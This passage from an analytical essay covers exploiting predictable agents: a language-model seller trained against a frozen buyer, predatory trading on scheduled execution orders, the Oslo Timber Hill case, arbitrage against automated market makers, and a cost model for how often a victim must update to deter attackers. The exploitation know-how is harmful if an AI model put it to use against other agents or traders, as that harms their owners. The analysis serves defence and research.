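The trained seller earned an average of 0.58, compared with −0.15 before training and 0.12 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. It sold to the richest buyer in 99.5% of its deals, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1, which contacted more buyers. So a buyer that had looked like a capable specialist gave up a lot of money once it was frozen and another model could train against it.

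It is unclear whether the new seller is a specialist or an exploiter of that buyer. A second test used five buyers, a wider range of budgets and free opening bids. The trained seller still did best, scoring 0.54 to GPT-5.1's 0.40, but its lead had shrunk from 0.46 to 0.14. The new rules explain some of the smaller lead, because the highest opening bid now came from the richest buyer 64% of the time, which made the task easier for every model. But all five buyers were saved at different points in the training run that produced the original buyer. The seller never faced an unfamiliar model or a weak one, so a habit shared by all five buyers could account for its remaining lead.

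### Parameters are not compute

An exploiter with 7 billion parameters and a victim with 120 billion might suggest a compute ratio of about 6%, but parameter counts don't measure training cost. Tabacof and Joglekar approximate the computation for a step of reinforcement learning as

C ≈ 2 · N · G + 6 · N · T

where N is the number of parameters used for each token, G is the number of tokens the model generates and T is the number it trains on. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore take more compute than a larger one trained on less. N can also be well below the advertised size. The 30B buyer and seller use only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

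All the trained models in these studies also started from weights that someone else had trained. The compute ratio between attacker and victim therefore depends on whether one counts that earlier training, as it does for the KataGo exploiter adapted to a new program. An attacker who downloads an open model needs compute only for the extra training, which took 56 GPU-hours for the coin-splitting exploiter. That is almost certainly a tiny fraction of what GPT-OSS-120B took to train, but Piche and colleagues give no figure for either victim, and Tabacof and Joglekar did not record GPU-hours for their sellers. These experiments therefore can't give a compute ratio to compare with KataGo's 14%.

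## Trading against predictable execution orders

In financial markets, the victim can be a much simpler program than a language model. Pension funds and other large investors often need to buy or sell more shares than the market can absorb at once. They give the order to an execution program, which trades it gradually over hours or days. Many of these programs follow a schedule fixed in advance. Anyone who works out the schedule knows which way the program will trade next, and may be able to profit without training a model.

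### Why investors split large orders

Suppose a fund wants to sell 1,000,000 shares. Every 100,000 shares sold permanently lower the price by one cent, and each trade executes at the price after its own impact. If the fund sells everything at once, it gets ten cents less than the starting price on every share, for a total cost of $100,000. If it sells in ten equal slices, it loses one cent a share on the first slice and ten on the last. The average is 5.5 cents, so splitting the order cuts the cost to $55,000.

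Selling slowly has less impact on the market but makes the final price more uncertain, because the market can move for other reasons in the meantime (Zhou, Chen and Xu, 2024, *Two Kinds of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time VWAP Targeting Execution*).

There are two standard schedules. Zheng, He and Yang (2023), in *Optimal Execution Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe both as solid baselines that need no prediction of the market. A time-weighted average price (TWAP) program trades evenly over a set period. Over five hours, the fund's program would sell 100,000 shares every half hour. A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) program tries to match the average price at which everyone traded that day, counting each trade by its size:

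VWAP = Σ (price × shares traded) / Σ (shares traded)

If 300,000 shares trade at $50.00 and 100,000 at $49.90, the VWAP is $49.975, while the plain average is $49.95. To match the VWAP, a program has to trade most when everyone else does. According to *An Adaptive Dual-level Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Trade Execution* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a stock's volume tends to be high at the opening, low in the middle of the day and higher again toward the close. Traders commonly divide the day's order to fit this U-shaped pattern. If 15% of a day's volume usually comes in the first half hour, the program sells 150,000 of its million shares then.

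### What an observer can infer

Equal slices at equal intervals are the easiest to spot. Someone who sees sales of 100,000 shares at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00 can guess that another will come at 11:30. A VWAP schedule is harder to spot because its slices vary in size and the largest ones come when other trading is heaviest. But anyone can calculate the usual volume pattern from past data, and an observer who recognizes the first slice of 150,000 shares can use that pattern to work out that the whole order is about a million.

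Slices of a large order can be hard to recognize when trading is anonymous, because a series of sell orders could come from one large seller or several unrelated ones.

Newer execution programs learn when to trade, but that doesn't necessarily make them less predictable. Kim and colleagues trained one that first divides the order among parts of the day, then chooses how much to sell at each step. It earns a reward of 1 if that amount is within 1% of the target, 0 if it is within 5%, and −1 otherwise, so training favors keeping to the schedule. The program then spreads each amount evenly over trades five seconds apart. They found that other ways of spreading it made no significant difference to how well the program tracked the VWAP, but they did not measure how easily another trader could notice the pattern.

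Zhou and colleagues warn that a run of one-sided orders can build up pressure in the order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell), and they recommend stealthy strategies. However, they train their own programs in simulated markets where no trader looks for such orders.

### A round trip around the fund's order

Suppose another trader knows about the fund's ten slices. The trader sells 100,000 shares first, at one cent below the starting price. The fund's slices then execute at two to eleven cents below the starting price instead of one to ten, which costs the fund an extra $10,000. When the fund has finished, the trader buys back 100,000 shares, which lifts the price by a cent. The trader therefore pays ten cents less than the starting price and gains nine cents a share, or $9,000. The remaining $1,000 goes to the investors who took the other side of the trader's two trades. Without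 the fund's order, the same round trip would lose the trader $1,000.

The trader can also profit after noticing the order late:

| When the trader sells | Trader's gain | Extra cost to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first slice | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| After three slices | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| After six slices | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| After nine slices | $0 | $1,000 |

The trader's profit here depends only on how many shares the fund has left to sell, not on the size or timing of the slices. If the program sold random amounts at random times, a trader who got in first would still make $9,000. Randomness protects the fund only by making the order take longer to recognize.

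If the trader expects the fund to sell but it turns out to be buying a million shares, the trader sells at one cent below the starting price and buys back at ten cents above it, losing $11,000. The trader therefore has to be right about the direction more than 55% of the time to make money on average.

### Predatory trading

The example assumes that nobody else reacts. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when a few large traders learn that one of them has to sell and all of them plan accordingly. In the model, long-term investors buy more shares only at a lower price and don't try to predict price swings. Each large trader can hold only a limited position, and together the large traders can trade only so fast without paying extra.

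In one numerical example, two large traders each hold eight shares, and the price is 116. One of them has to sell everything. The other, the predator, sells its eight shares at the same time, and their combined sales push the price down to 100. The predator then buys ten shares, and the price settles at 110. The forced seller gets an average of 108 a share. It would have averaged 112 if it had sold alone and in secret, so predation costs it 32 in total, and the predator gains exactly that amount.

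The predator keeps selling even when the price is below 110, the price's final level. It sells its last share at an average of 101 and can buy it back at 100.50, because the other trader is still pushing the price down.

Competition among predators partly protects the seller. When several predators want to buy back at a low price, each tries to buy before the others. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare cases in which a third of the large traders have to sell and total holdings stay the same. By their formulas, the price falls 3.3 points below its final level with two predators, 0.8 with six and 0.3 with eighteen. Even with an unlimited number of predators, the sellers get less than they would by selling in secret, because the price drops sooner.

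### The cost of keeping to the schedule

A constant rate of selling, which is what TWAP prescribes, is the best policy in a standard model as long as nobody is trading against it. Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, in *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, use the pricing rule

P = U + γX + λY

where U is the value of the asset's future payments, X is the number of shares that the large traders hold together, and Y is the rate at which they are buying (negative when they sell). The constant γ sets the permanent impact of a trade. The constant λ sets a temporary impact that depends on speed and disappears when trading stops. A lone seller with a block of Δx shares and a deadline T does best to sell at a constant rate, at a cost of (γ/2 + λ/T) · Δx².

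If a predator is also trading, both sides do better by changing their timing. In equilibrium, the seller sells quickly at the start and again near the deadline. The predator sells alongside it at first, then buys back.

Under the pricing rule of Carlin and colleagues, the predator's best response to a seller that keeps to a constant rate is to sell fast at first, slow down steadily until halfway through, and then buy back at a rising rate. The predator gains γ²T/(48λ) · Δx², and the seller loses twice as much. Carlin and colleagues do not work out this case themselves, but the table uses the values from one of their examples (γ = 10, with λ, T and Δx all equal to 1), in which the block is worth 50 at the starting price.

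| Case | Seller's total cost | Part due to the predator | Predator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predator, seller at a constant rate | 6.0 | – | – |
| Predator, both sides adjust | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Predator, seller keeps to a constant rate | 10.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

These price impacts are far larger than those of an ordinary order, but comparing the rows is still useful. The seller loses almost three quarters more to the predator by keeping to the schedule, although the predator gains only about 30% more. When both sides adjust, the predator always gains between half and four fifths of what the seller loses. Trading speeds up, so the large traders as a group lose money to everyone else.

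### Why traders might hold back

Predatory trading costs the victim more than it earns the predator, so two large traders who each sometimes need to sell would both be better off leaving each other alone. Carlin and colleagues show when this restraint can last without a formal agreement. In their model, each trader has some chance of having to sell a large block in each period, and if one ever preys on the other, they prey on each other from then on. Restraint lasts if each trader values future cooperation more than the immediate profit from preying once.

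If each trader needs to sell in half of all periods, the values in the table make restraint possible when a dollar next period is worth at least 73 cents today. If each needs to sell in only one period in ten, the minimum rises to 95 cents, because a trader has to wait longer to benefit from the other's restraint.

Cooperation also requires that the two traders be forced to sell about equally often. When forced sales are rare, even very patient traders will cooperate only if the one who needs to sell less often does so at least half to four fifths as often as the other, depending on γ, λ and T. A firm that never has large orders of its own has no reason to hold back, so this kind of restraint gives a fund no protection from a specialist that only trades against other people's orders.

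Traders also show the least restraint when it would help the most. In a second version of the model, the size of the forced sale varies, and cooperation breaks down when the sale is so large that the immediate profit is worth more than continued cooperation. Carlin and colleagues suggest this is one reason markets are usually liquid (easy to trade in without moving the price) but occasionally lose that liquidity. They cite research that found only 14 months of unusually low liquidity across the US market between 1962 and 1999. The pattern fits their model, but many other kinds of shock could produce it.

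### The case for announcing an order

Announcing an order in advance, a practice known as sunshine trading, can sometimes make it cheaper to execute, even though other traders can exploit an order they know about. Buyers usually want a discount from a large seller in case the seller has bad news about the company. A seller with such news would want to sell before it spread, so an advance announcement is some evidence that the seller has none. The announcement also gives buyers time to raise money.

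Brunnermeier and Pedersen accept part of this argument. Their model gives a condition for when other large traders will buy from an announced seller instead of selling alongside it. If one trader has to sell and there are m others, the others start buying immediately when each holds less than

(m − 1) / m

of the most it is able to hold. With two other traders, the threshold is half of their limit, and with ten it is 90%. With only one, the threshold is zero, so it always preys on the seller. An announcement is therefore more likely to help if it reaches many potential buyers with money to spare.

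They also argue that traders won't keep that much money in reserve, because unused capacity earns nothing until somebody has to sell cheaply. If π is the chance that one of the traders will have to sell, each trader in their model fills at least 1 − π/m of its limit beforehand. This is always above the threshold, so a forced sale always leads to predation. The result assumes that the group of large traders is fixed and that long-term investors don't respond to announcements. Brunnermeier and Pedersen acknowledge that a public announcement might attract more of those investors by convincing them that the seller has no bad news, an effect their model leaves out.

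### Evidence from real markets

Large trades move prices in real markets, and part of the movement lasts. Carlin and colleagues cite Cheng and Madhavan (1997), who measured the lasting price change from block trades on the New York Stock Exchange. It averaged 0.056% for blocks of 10,000 to 20,000 shares and 0.151% for blocks of over 50,000. On a $50 share, 0.151% is about 7.5 cents, so assuming a change of one cent per 100,000 shares is mild by the standards of that period.

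The clearest evidence that traders act ahead of predictable orders comes from stock indexes. When a company joins an index, index funds have to buy its shares whatever the price. Since 1989, Standard & Poor's has announced changes to its S&P 500 index about a week in advance. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite Lynch and Mendenhall (1997), who found that an added stock rose sharply on the day of the announcement, kept rising until it joined the index, and then gave back part of the gain. This pattern would be expected if traders bought early and sold to the index funds, but the timing doesn't fit perfectly. High trading volume on the day before the change suggests that many index funds bought that day. If so, under Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the price should have started to fall a day earlier than it did, unless the early buyers were colluding or there was only one of them.

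Evidence about traders in distress is harder to interpret. In 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost so much money that it had to reduce its positions, and other firms knew roughly what it held. A 2002 study by Cai found that floor traders in Chicago exploited their knowledge of the fund's positions in Treasury bond futures. *Business Week* reported that Goldman Sachs and others had sold the same assets as the fund. Goldman acknowledged selling but said that it had acted honorably and had no confidential information. A firm that sees a rival in trouble may also sell to reduce its own risk, which would look much the same from outside as selling to exploit the rival.

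Crude-oil funds are a better test of what happens to routine orders. They hold futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a set price on a later date. Before a contract expires, the fund has to sell it and buy a later one, which traders call rolling. These trades are large, and other traders can predict them. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* that, on balance, strategic traders take the other side of such trades when the market is resilient, meaning that prices recover after a large trade.

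The outcome of the earlier example depends on resilience. If the price returned to its starting level after every trade, the trader would still sell at one cent below that level but would have to buy back at one cent above it, losing $2,000, and the fund's slices would cost it no more than before. The trader would do better to buy from the fund at the temporarily low price and sell after the recovery. That would help the fund, because more buyers mean a smaller drop.

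Rolling was still expensive. Bessembinder and colleagues put the average cost at 3% a year, or $3 million for a fund with $100 million in oil futures. They attribute this cost to the large volume of trading that rolls involve. The figure therefore doesn't measure what predators took, since a fund trading this much can pay heavily even when others compete to take the other side of its trades.

Some evidence suggests that traders also show restraint. Carlin and colleagues describe an incident in August 2004 in which Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes and, according to rival traders, bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. The trades weren't illegal, but other banks complained that Citigroup had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. The complaint suggests that large dealers normally expected each other to hold back. It is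 weak evidence about anonymous markets, where nobody would know whom to punish.

### Learned attacks on trading programs

None of the predators described so far had to be a learned agent. Researchers have also trained attacks on trading programs, but mostly in simulation or on recorded data.

An early attack targeted the data that a program receives. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) built three neural networks that used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The networks were right about two thirds of the time on real minute-by-minute data for S&P 500 stocks from 2017 and 2018. The attacker prepared a single small pattern of changes to the price data in advance and could add it to the live feed at any time to push the prediction in a chosen direction.

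Nehemya and colleagues found this pattern using only 120 examples from three trading days. They started with no change, repeatedly added the smallest addition they could find that would make a network give the chosen answer on enough of the examples, and shrank the total whenever it exceeded a size limit. The pattern worked on data from later weeks, including against networks whose details the attacker didn't know.

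The attack needed very little data, but it required access that an ordinary trader doesn't have. The attacker must be a dishonest broker or break into either a broker's systems or the connection to the victim. An attacker who could only place orders would have to move the real market. Nehemya and colleagues describe earlier work that did this by finding orders that would mislead a trading program, but the method was limited to thinly traded stocks because the order book for other stocks could change completely before the attacker had finished.

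More recent simulations let learning agents trade against predictable investors. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which the victims are momentum traders, also called positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The exploiters are AI speculators that learn by Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate of the profit from every action in every situation and updates it after seeing the result. In the experiments on price manipulation, the speculators can also plan ahead by anticipating how a trade now will affect later prices.

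The speculators learned to respond to a real rise in an asset's value by buying until the price overshot it, then selling to the momentum traders as the price came back down. Simpler versions that only reacted to past results did not do this. Using the earlier example, suppose a speculator buys 100,000 shares, raising the price by one cent, and momentum traders respond by buying 300,000, raising it by another three. The speculator paid one cent above the original price and sells at three cents above it, making $2,000. This speculator causes the orders it profits from, so it needs to know only the rule that produces them, whereas a predator has to discover an order that already exists.

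Several speculators have to act together for this to work well, and Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives two reasons why that should be difficult. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If the price never gets that high, the others have little chance to punish one who stops cooperating. When momentum trading was strong, the simulated speculators overcame both problems without communicating, by learning rules that depended on whether the price had crossed certain levels. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents the research as showing how AI speculators could manipulate momentum traders. The experiments were simulations, and no real investor lost money in them.

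Goldstein argues that the results are still quite credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike people, don't react to being in a laboratory. This answers one objection to laboratory experiments, but the researchers chose how the momentum traders behave and how many speculators compete. Goldstein also acknowledges that there are no data on which real traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the result against actual trades.

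*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. If so, human traders too could become easier to exploit, even if they follow no written schedule. This argument is theoretical, and execution programs are a more immediate target because their rules are much simpler.

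### What the exploiter has to pay for

Trading against a known TWAP order takes almost no computation. Finding out that the order exists is usually harder, and the easiest way is often through a business relationship. A bank that lends to a hedge fund may know when the fund will have to sell, and a broker sees its clients' orders. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest that this is why large funds are secretive and spread their business over several banks and brokers, so that none of them sees the whole position. Using a client's confidential order can also be illegal.

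An outsider has to infer orders from market data and will find it hard to tell whether the method works. In the example, the trader expects to gain nine cents a share. If the stock typically moves 50 cents for unrelated reasons while the fund is selling, the trader would need results from about 120 similar orders to be reasonably confident that the average profit was above zero. The exploiter that beat KataGo could play a million games against a frozen copy, but a trader gets only one attempt at each real order, and the fund may change its program before the trader has seen enough of them. Past data provide more examples, but the trader can't learn from them how the market would have responded to the trader's own sales.

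Speed also costs money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that predation is more profitable for someone who can sell before the victim does. In their example with two traders, a predator that sold its eight shares before the other trader started would gain 64 instead of 32. The fund's slices are half an hour apart, so an ordinary computer is fast enough to react to them, but it may be too slow to beat other predators. Zheng, He and Yang collected data from three cryptocurrency exchanges and found that the exchanges' servers were in Hong Kong, Tokyo and Singapore. They note that high-frequency traders put their machines as close as possible to an exchange. A trader who wanted to be fast on all three exchanges would therefore need equipment in three cities.

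The trader also needs capital. At $50 a share, the position in the example is worth $5 million, and an unrelated price move of 50 cents against the trader could lose it $50,000 on a trade with an expected gain of $9,000. A trader that owns no shares has to borrow them to sell. If the price rises before it buys them back, it may have to put up more cash. Its lender can also force it to close the position at a loss, and other traders can then exploit its forced purchases.

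Market rules can add to these costs. The US up-tick rule, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe it, banned the sale of borrowed shares in a falling market, so only traders who already owned the stock could join the selling. They also consider halting trade and holding an auction in which all orders execute at one price. With a single predator, this would reduce the overshoot in their example from ten points to two. But the forced seller would get 108 for each of its eight shares, the same average it got when the predator sold alongside it, because selling the whole block at one price gives up the benefit of splitting it.

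## Trading against fixed pricing rules

A market maker has to show its prices to everyone, unlike an execution program, which tries to hide its orders. The market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. If a fixed rule sets those prices, other traders can learn how the rule responds by trading with the market maker.

### Timber Hill's quotes

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders worked out the behavior of a program that quoted prices for thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the traders as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They didn't know each other and found the weakness separately. According to Information Age, Larsen said, "After acting against it a few times,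 you see how it behaves."

Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in their case, describes the weakness. The program raised both of its prices after someone bought from it and lowered both after someone sold to it, regardless of how many shares had changed hands. The traders would buy a large block, push the prices up with several small purchases, and then sell everything back. In the following made-up example, each trade moves both prices by half a krone:

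| Trader's action | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 99.00 | 100.00 |
| Buys 1,000 shares at 100.00 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| Buys 10 shares five times, at 100.50 to 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Sells 1,000 shares at 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Sells the other 50 at 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |

The trader pays 105,075 kroner in total and gets back 107,075, a profit of 2,000. If the program had instead moved its prices by half a krone per 1,000 shares, the five small purchases would barely have affected them, and the trader would have lost about 550 kroner.

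Larsen and Veiby also used the pattern in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They had to finish within a few minutes, before other traders moved the price, and they sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged one of them with 42 instances that earned 243,000 kroner and the other with 30 that earned 156,442, both before brokerage fees. That is between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance, or roughly $75,000 in total at the exchange rates of the time.

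The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms, and on March 14, 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. According to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation by the exchange's head of investigations, the exchange examined well over 100 instances. In October 2010, a district court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated a total of 270,000 kroner from them. An appeals court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

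All five judges agreed that the trades fit the legal definition of manipulation, because the small purchases falsely signaled interest in the shares. The majority acquitted anyway, under a general exception for conduct that lawmakers had not meant to punish. The men had traded openly and on a small scale, and had done little harm to the wider market. The ruling does not make it generally legal to manipulate prices when the other side is a program. *Robotsaken*, a presentation by the prosecutor (Knudsen, 2012), stresses that the ruling depended on the facts of the case and that the majority had doubts.

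The judges also disagreed about how to view a program that repeats a mistake. Justice Webster, for the majority, wrote that a firm might sensibly accept some losses to traders who adapt to its program, because a better program could cost more than it saved. Justice Tønder, dissenting, answered that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped. The program could not detect the losses, so the traders continued for months. Timber Hill eventually stopped its program from changing prices after every trade, however small.

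### A pool that sets its price by formula

Automated market makers on blockchains use pricing rules that anyone can read. Each is a program that holds a pool of two assets and exchanges one for the other. Members of the public deposit the assets and share the trading fees. Many pools follow the constant-product rule:

x · y = K

Here x and y are the amounts of the two assets, and K stays the same when someone trades. A pool with 1,000 ether (a cryptocurrency) and $2,000,000 has a K of 2 billion. Its price for a very small trade is y/x, or $2,000 per ether. Each purchase of ether lowers x, so y has to rise, and the price rises too.

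Suppose the price of ether on other exchanges rises to $2,100. The pool still offers ether at $2,000 because its price depends only on its reserves and changes only when somebody trades, as *Active Liquidity On Chain* (2026) explains. An arbitrageur, someone who profits from price differences between markets, can buy from the pool until its price also reaches $2,100. Ignoring fees, the arbitrageur buys 24.1 ether for $49,390 and sells it elsewhere for $50,610, a gain of $1,220.

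If the outside price then falls back to $2,000, an arbitrageur can sell the 24.1 ether back to the pool and gain another $1,190. The pool now holds what it started with, but its depositors would be $2,410 richer if they had made the same two trades at outside prices. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022) named this shortfall loss-versus-rebalancing in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*.

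They also derived how fast it builds up. After a small price change, the arbitrageur pays on average a price halfway between the old and the new one, and so gains half the change on each unit. The number of units also grows with the size of the change, so the gain grows with its square. In a constant-product pool, a price change of r, as a fraction of the price, costs r²/8 of the pool's value. If σ is the asset's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily price change), the squares of all the small changes in a day add up to about σ². Therefore

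loss per day = (σ²/8) × value of the pool

At 5% daily volatility, σ²/8 is 0.0025/8, or about 0.03% a day. The example pool, worth $4 million, would lose $1,250 a day, or about 11% of its value over a year at that volatility.

The formula assumes that the outside price moves without jumps. It also assumes that arbitrageurs can trade any quantity at that price, pay no fees, and can trade with the pool at any moment. Milionis and colleagues tested it on a large ether pool run by Uniswap, the best-known automated market maker, from August 2021 to July 2022. Trading fees minus the predicted loss came to 8.2% a year. The pool's measured return, after removing gains and losses from ether's own price every minute, was 9.0%.

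That pool earned more in fees than it lost to arbitrageurs, but others did not. *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity* (Fritsch and Canidio, 2024) compared actual fees with simulated arbitrage losses for 2022 and 2023. In one of the most heavily traded pools on a newer version of Uniswap, fees covered only about 80% of the losses. In pools on the older version, fees were about three times the losses by 2023. A pricing rule with a known, permanent weakness can therefore still be worth using if other traders pay enough in fees.

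### What faster correction is worth

A blockchain carries out trades in batches called blocks, and between blocks nobody can correct the pool's price. Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, calculated how much the interval matters. If the pool charges a fee of γ, arbitrageurs ignore any price gap smaller than the fee. With an average interval of Δt days between blocks, the share of blocks that offer a profitable trade is

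p = 1 / (1 + (γ/σ) · √(2/Δt))

and arbitrageurs earn about p times the loss in the earlier formula. For the $4 million pool at 5% daily volatility, this gives the following profits, rounded to the nearest $10:

| Time between blocks | Arbitrage profit per day, 0.05% fee | Arbitrage profit per day, 0.3% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $910 | $380 |
| 12 seconds (Ethereum) | $570 | $150 |
| 2 seconds | $320 | $70 |
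| 0.2 seconds | $120 | $20 |

Without a fee, the profit would be about $1,250 in every row, because faster blocks would only split the same total among more trades. With a fee, shorter intervals give the price less time to move far enough for a trade to be profitable. When blocks are already fast, profit falls in proportion to the square root of the interval, so making blocks a hundred times as frequent cuts profit to about a tenth. The pool collects the rest of the $1,250 as fees. With 12-second blocks and a 0.05% fee, arbitrageurs keep about $570 and pay the pool about $680.

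The later paper still assumes that the price moves without jumps. It also leaves out the cost of using the blockchain and assumes that arbitrageurs compete so hard that none waits for a bigger price gap. Competition may be weaker in practice, since *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) found that three large traders dominate this kind of arbitrage on Ethereum.

With real prices, shorter block intervals reduce arbitrage losses less than the formula predicts. Fritsch and Canidio repeated their simulation with six months of price data from the exchange Binance. Cutting the interval from 12 seconds to a tenth of a second reduced losses by between 20% and 70%, depending on the pair of assets, whereas the formula predicts a reduction of 84% for the example pool with a 0.05% fee. Sudden price jumps are a likely reason. If the price jumps by 2% at once, arbitrageurs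 can exploit the whole gap at the next block, however soon it comes. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) attributes most arbitrage opportunities to such jumps and concludes that shorter intervals are unlikely to reduce profits. Fritsch and Canidio's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, since losses fell for every pair they studied.

The blockchain Base provided a live test in July 2025, when it cut its effective interval from 2 seconds to 0.2. In *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain*, Jia and Yu (2026) studied an ether pool there with a 0.05% fee. Arbitrageurs' gross profit fell 29%, from $10,200 a day to $7,200. Over the same period, it rose 19% in a similar pool on Arbitrum, a blockchain that had not changed its speed. Relative to that pool, profit on Base fell about 41%, while the formula predicts a 62% fall at 5% volatility. Some of the fall probably came from depositors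 withdrawing money, because a smaller pool loses less to arbitrageurs.

Although the pool lost less, the arbitrageurs' profit after blockchain fees rose by 40%, from $4,500 to $6,300 a day. With slow blocks, rival arbitrageurs often landed in the same block and bid against each other to go first, so they spent 56% of their gross profit on fees. With fast blocks, whoever arrived first had usually finished trading before a rival could bid, and the share spent on fees fell to 12%.

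Faster blocks also gave an alert depositor time to withdraw before an arbitrage trade, which left the other depositors with a larger share of the loss. Jia and Yu identified one depositor on Base that did this and found that its profits rose. The amount available to trade near the current price fell by about 19%, and trading became more expensive for ordinary users.

A pool can avoid waiting for arbitrageurs by taking its price from an outside feed. *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* (2026) proposes such a design, which leaves traders much less to gain from an outdated price. The design does not protect against traders who can predict the next price move, and it lets them trade larger amounts because the pool can offer more at the current price.

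### Differences from learned agents

The weakness of a constant-product pool is public before anyone deposits money in it, and Larsen needed only a few trades to understand Timber Hill's program. Finding KataGo's weakness took 2,223 GPU-days, and an update to KataGo can make that work useless. An arbitrageur has no comparable work to lose when the pool's price changes.

An arbitrage trade also corrects the error it exploits, because it moves the pool's price to the correct level or to within the fee of it. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one can view the pool's loss as a subsidy to traders for correcting its price. KataGo, by contrast, stays the same after a loss until its developers retrain it, and the new version may have other weaknesses. The pool's formula uses volatility, which anyone can measure, to predict how quickly errors return.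 Nobody has a comparable figure for how quickly new weaknesses appear in a learned agent.

Two of the results probably apply more widely. Correcting a pool more often reduced arbitrage profits only because each trade carried a fee. Frequent updates to a learned agent should likewise work better if every attack takes money or effort. The results on price jumps suggest that frequent updates help less against a serious weakness that appears suddenly, because an attacker who already knows how to exploit it can do a lot of damage before the first correction.

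## When exploiting pays, and how often a victim must update to stop it

An attacker pays to find an exploit once, then earns a little from each use until the victim changes. Suppose the exploit costs F to find and earns g per interaction, after the cost of the interaction itself. With n interactions a day for T days, the attacker makes

profit = gnT − F

This is positive only if T is longer than F/(gn).

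For example, let F be $60,000, roughly what the computation for the final cyclic exploiter would cost at Google's three-year rate. Beating KataGo earns no money, so the income in this example is hypothetical. At $2 from each of 500 interactions a day, the attacker earns $1,000 a day and breaks even after 60 days. If an update makes the exploit useless before then, the attacker loses money.

After the update, the attacker may be able to adapt the old exploit for a fraction φ of F. Tseng and colleagues adapted the cyclic exploiter to a different Go program using 18% of the computation that the original exploiter took, so 0.2 is a reasonable value for φ. Adapting then costs $12,000, which the attacker recovers if the new version stays in use for more than 12 days.

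An attacker who hasn't started yet can also plan to attack several versions in a row. Over K versions, the costs come to F + (K − 1)φF and the income to KgnT. The longest update interval that leaves no profit is therefore

T = F/(gn) × (1 + (K − 1)φ) / K

| Versions the attacker expects to exploit | Longest interval that removes the profit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days |
| 2 | 36 days |
| 5 | 22 days |
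| 10 | 17 days |
| No limit | 12 days |

Updating every 30 days would deter an attacker who expects to exploit one or two versions, but not one who expects to exploit five. If updates are less than 12 days apart, no attacker's plan makes money. If adapting also takes D days, during which the attacker earns nothing, each later version can stay in use D days longer without becoming profitable to exploit. An owner who updates faster than the attacker can adapt is safe from that attacker, however cheap adapting is.

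### Which costs matter

The victim's development cost doesn't appear in any of these formulas. If KataGo had taken ten times as much compute to train, the cyclic exploiter's compute ratio would have been 1.4% instead of 14%, but the attacker in the example would still need 60 days to break even. Development cost can matter indirectly, because an expensive agent may have more users to attack or cost more to retrain.

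Each side should also ignore what it has already spent when deciding what to do next. Suppose the owner updates every 20 days, and the attacker has spent $72,000 exploiting two versions and earned only $40,000. The attacker does better to continue, because the third exploit will cost $12,000 and earn $20,000. Judging by the average cost so far, $36,000 per version, would wrongly lead it to stop.

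The owner has a similar choice to make about the next update. Let c be the cost of an update and ℓ the victim's loss per interaction. Updating every T days costs c/T a day, and if this drives the attacker away, it saves ℓn a day. With T set to φF/(gn), the interval that deters even a patient attacker, updating is worthwhile if

c / (φF) < ℓ / g

The number of interactions doesn't affect whether deterrence is worth paying for, because a busier attack does more damage but also requires more frequent updates. When the victim loses exactly what the attacker gains, deterrence is worth paying for only if an update costs less than adapting the exploit. At $5,000 an update, the owner in the example would spend $417 a day to save $1,000. At $20,000, it would spend $1,667 a day, which makes sense only if each interaction costs the victim more than $3.33. The victim can lose more than the attacker gains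 in games that aren't zero-sum, as with lying in the coin-splitting game.

### Sharing, reuse and detection

Attackers can share the cost of an exploit. If ten of them split the $60,000 and each has its own 500 interactions a day, they break even in 6 days. After an update, they break even in about 29 hours. Such sharing is common in ordinary computer crime. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) write in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers who target large numbers of computers seldom build their own exploits and mostly use a shared pool, some of which is for rent.

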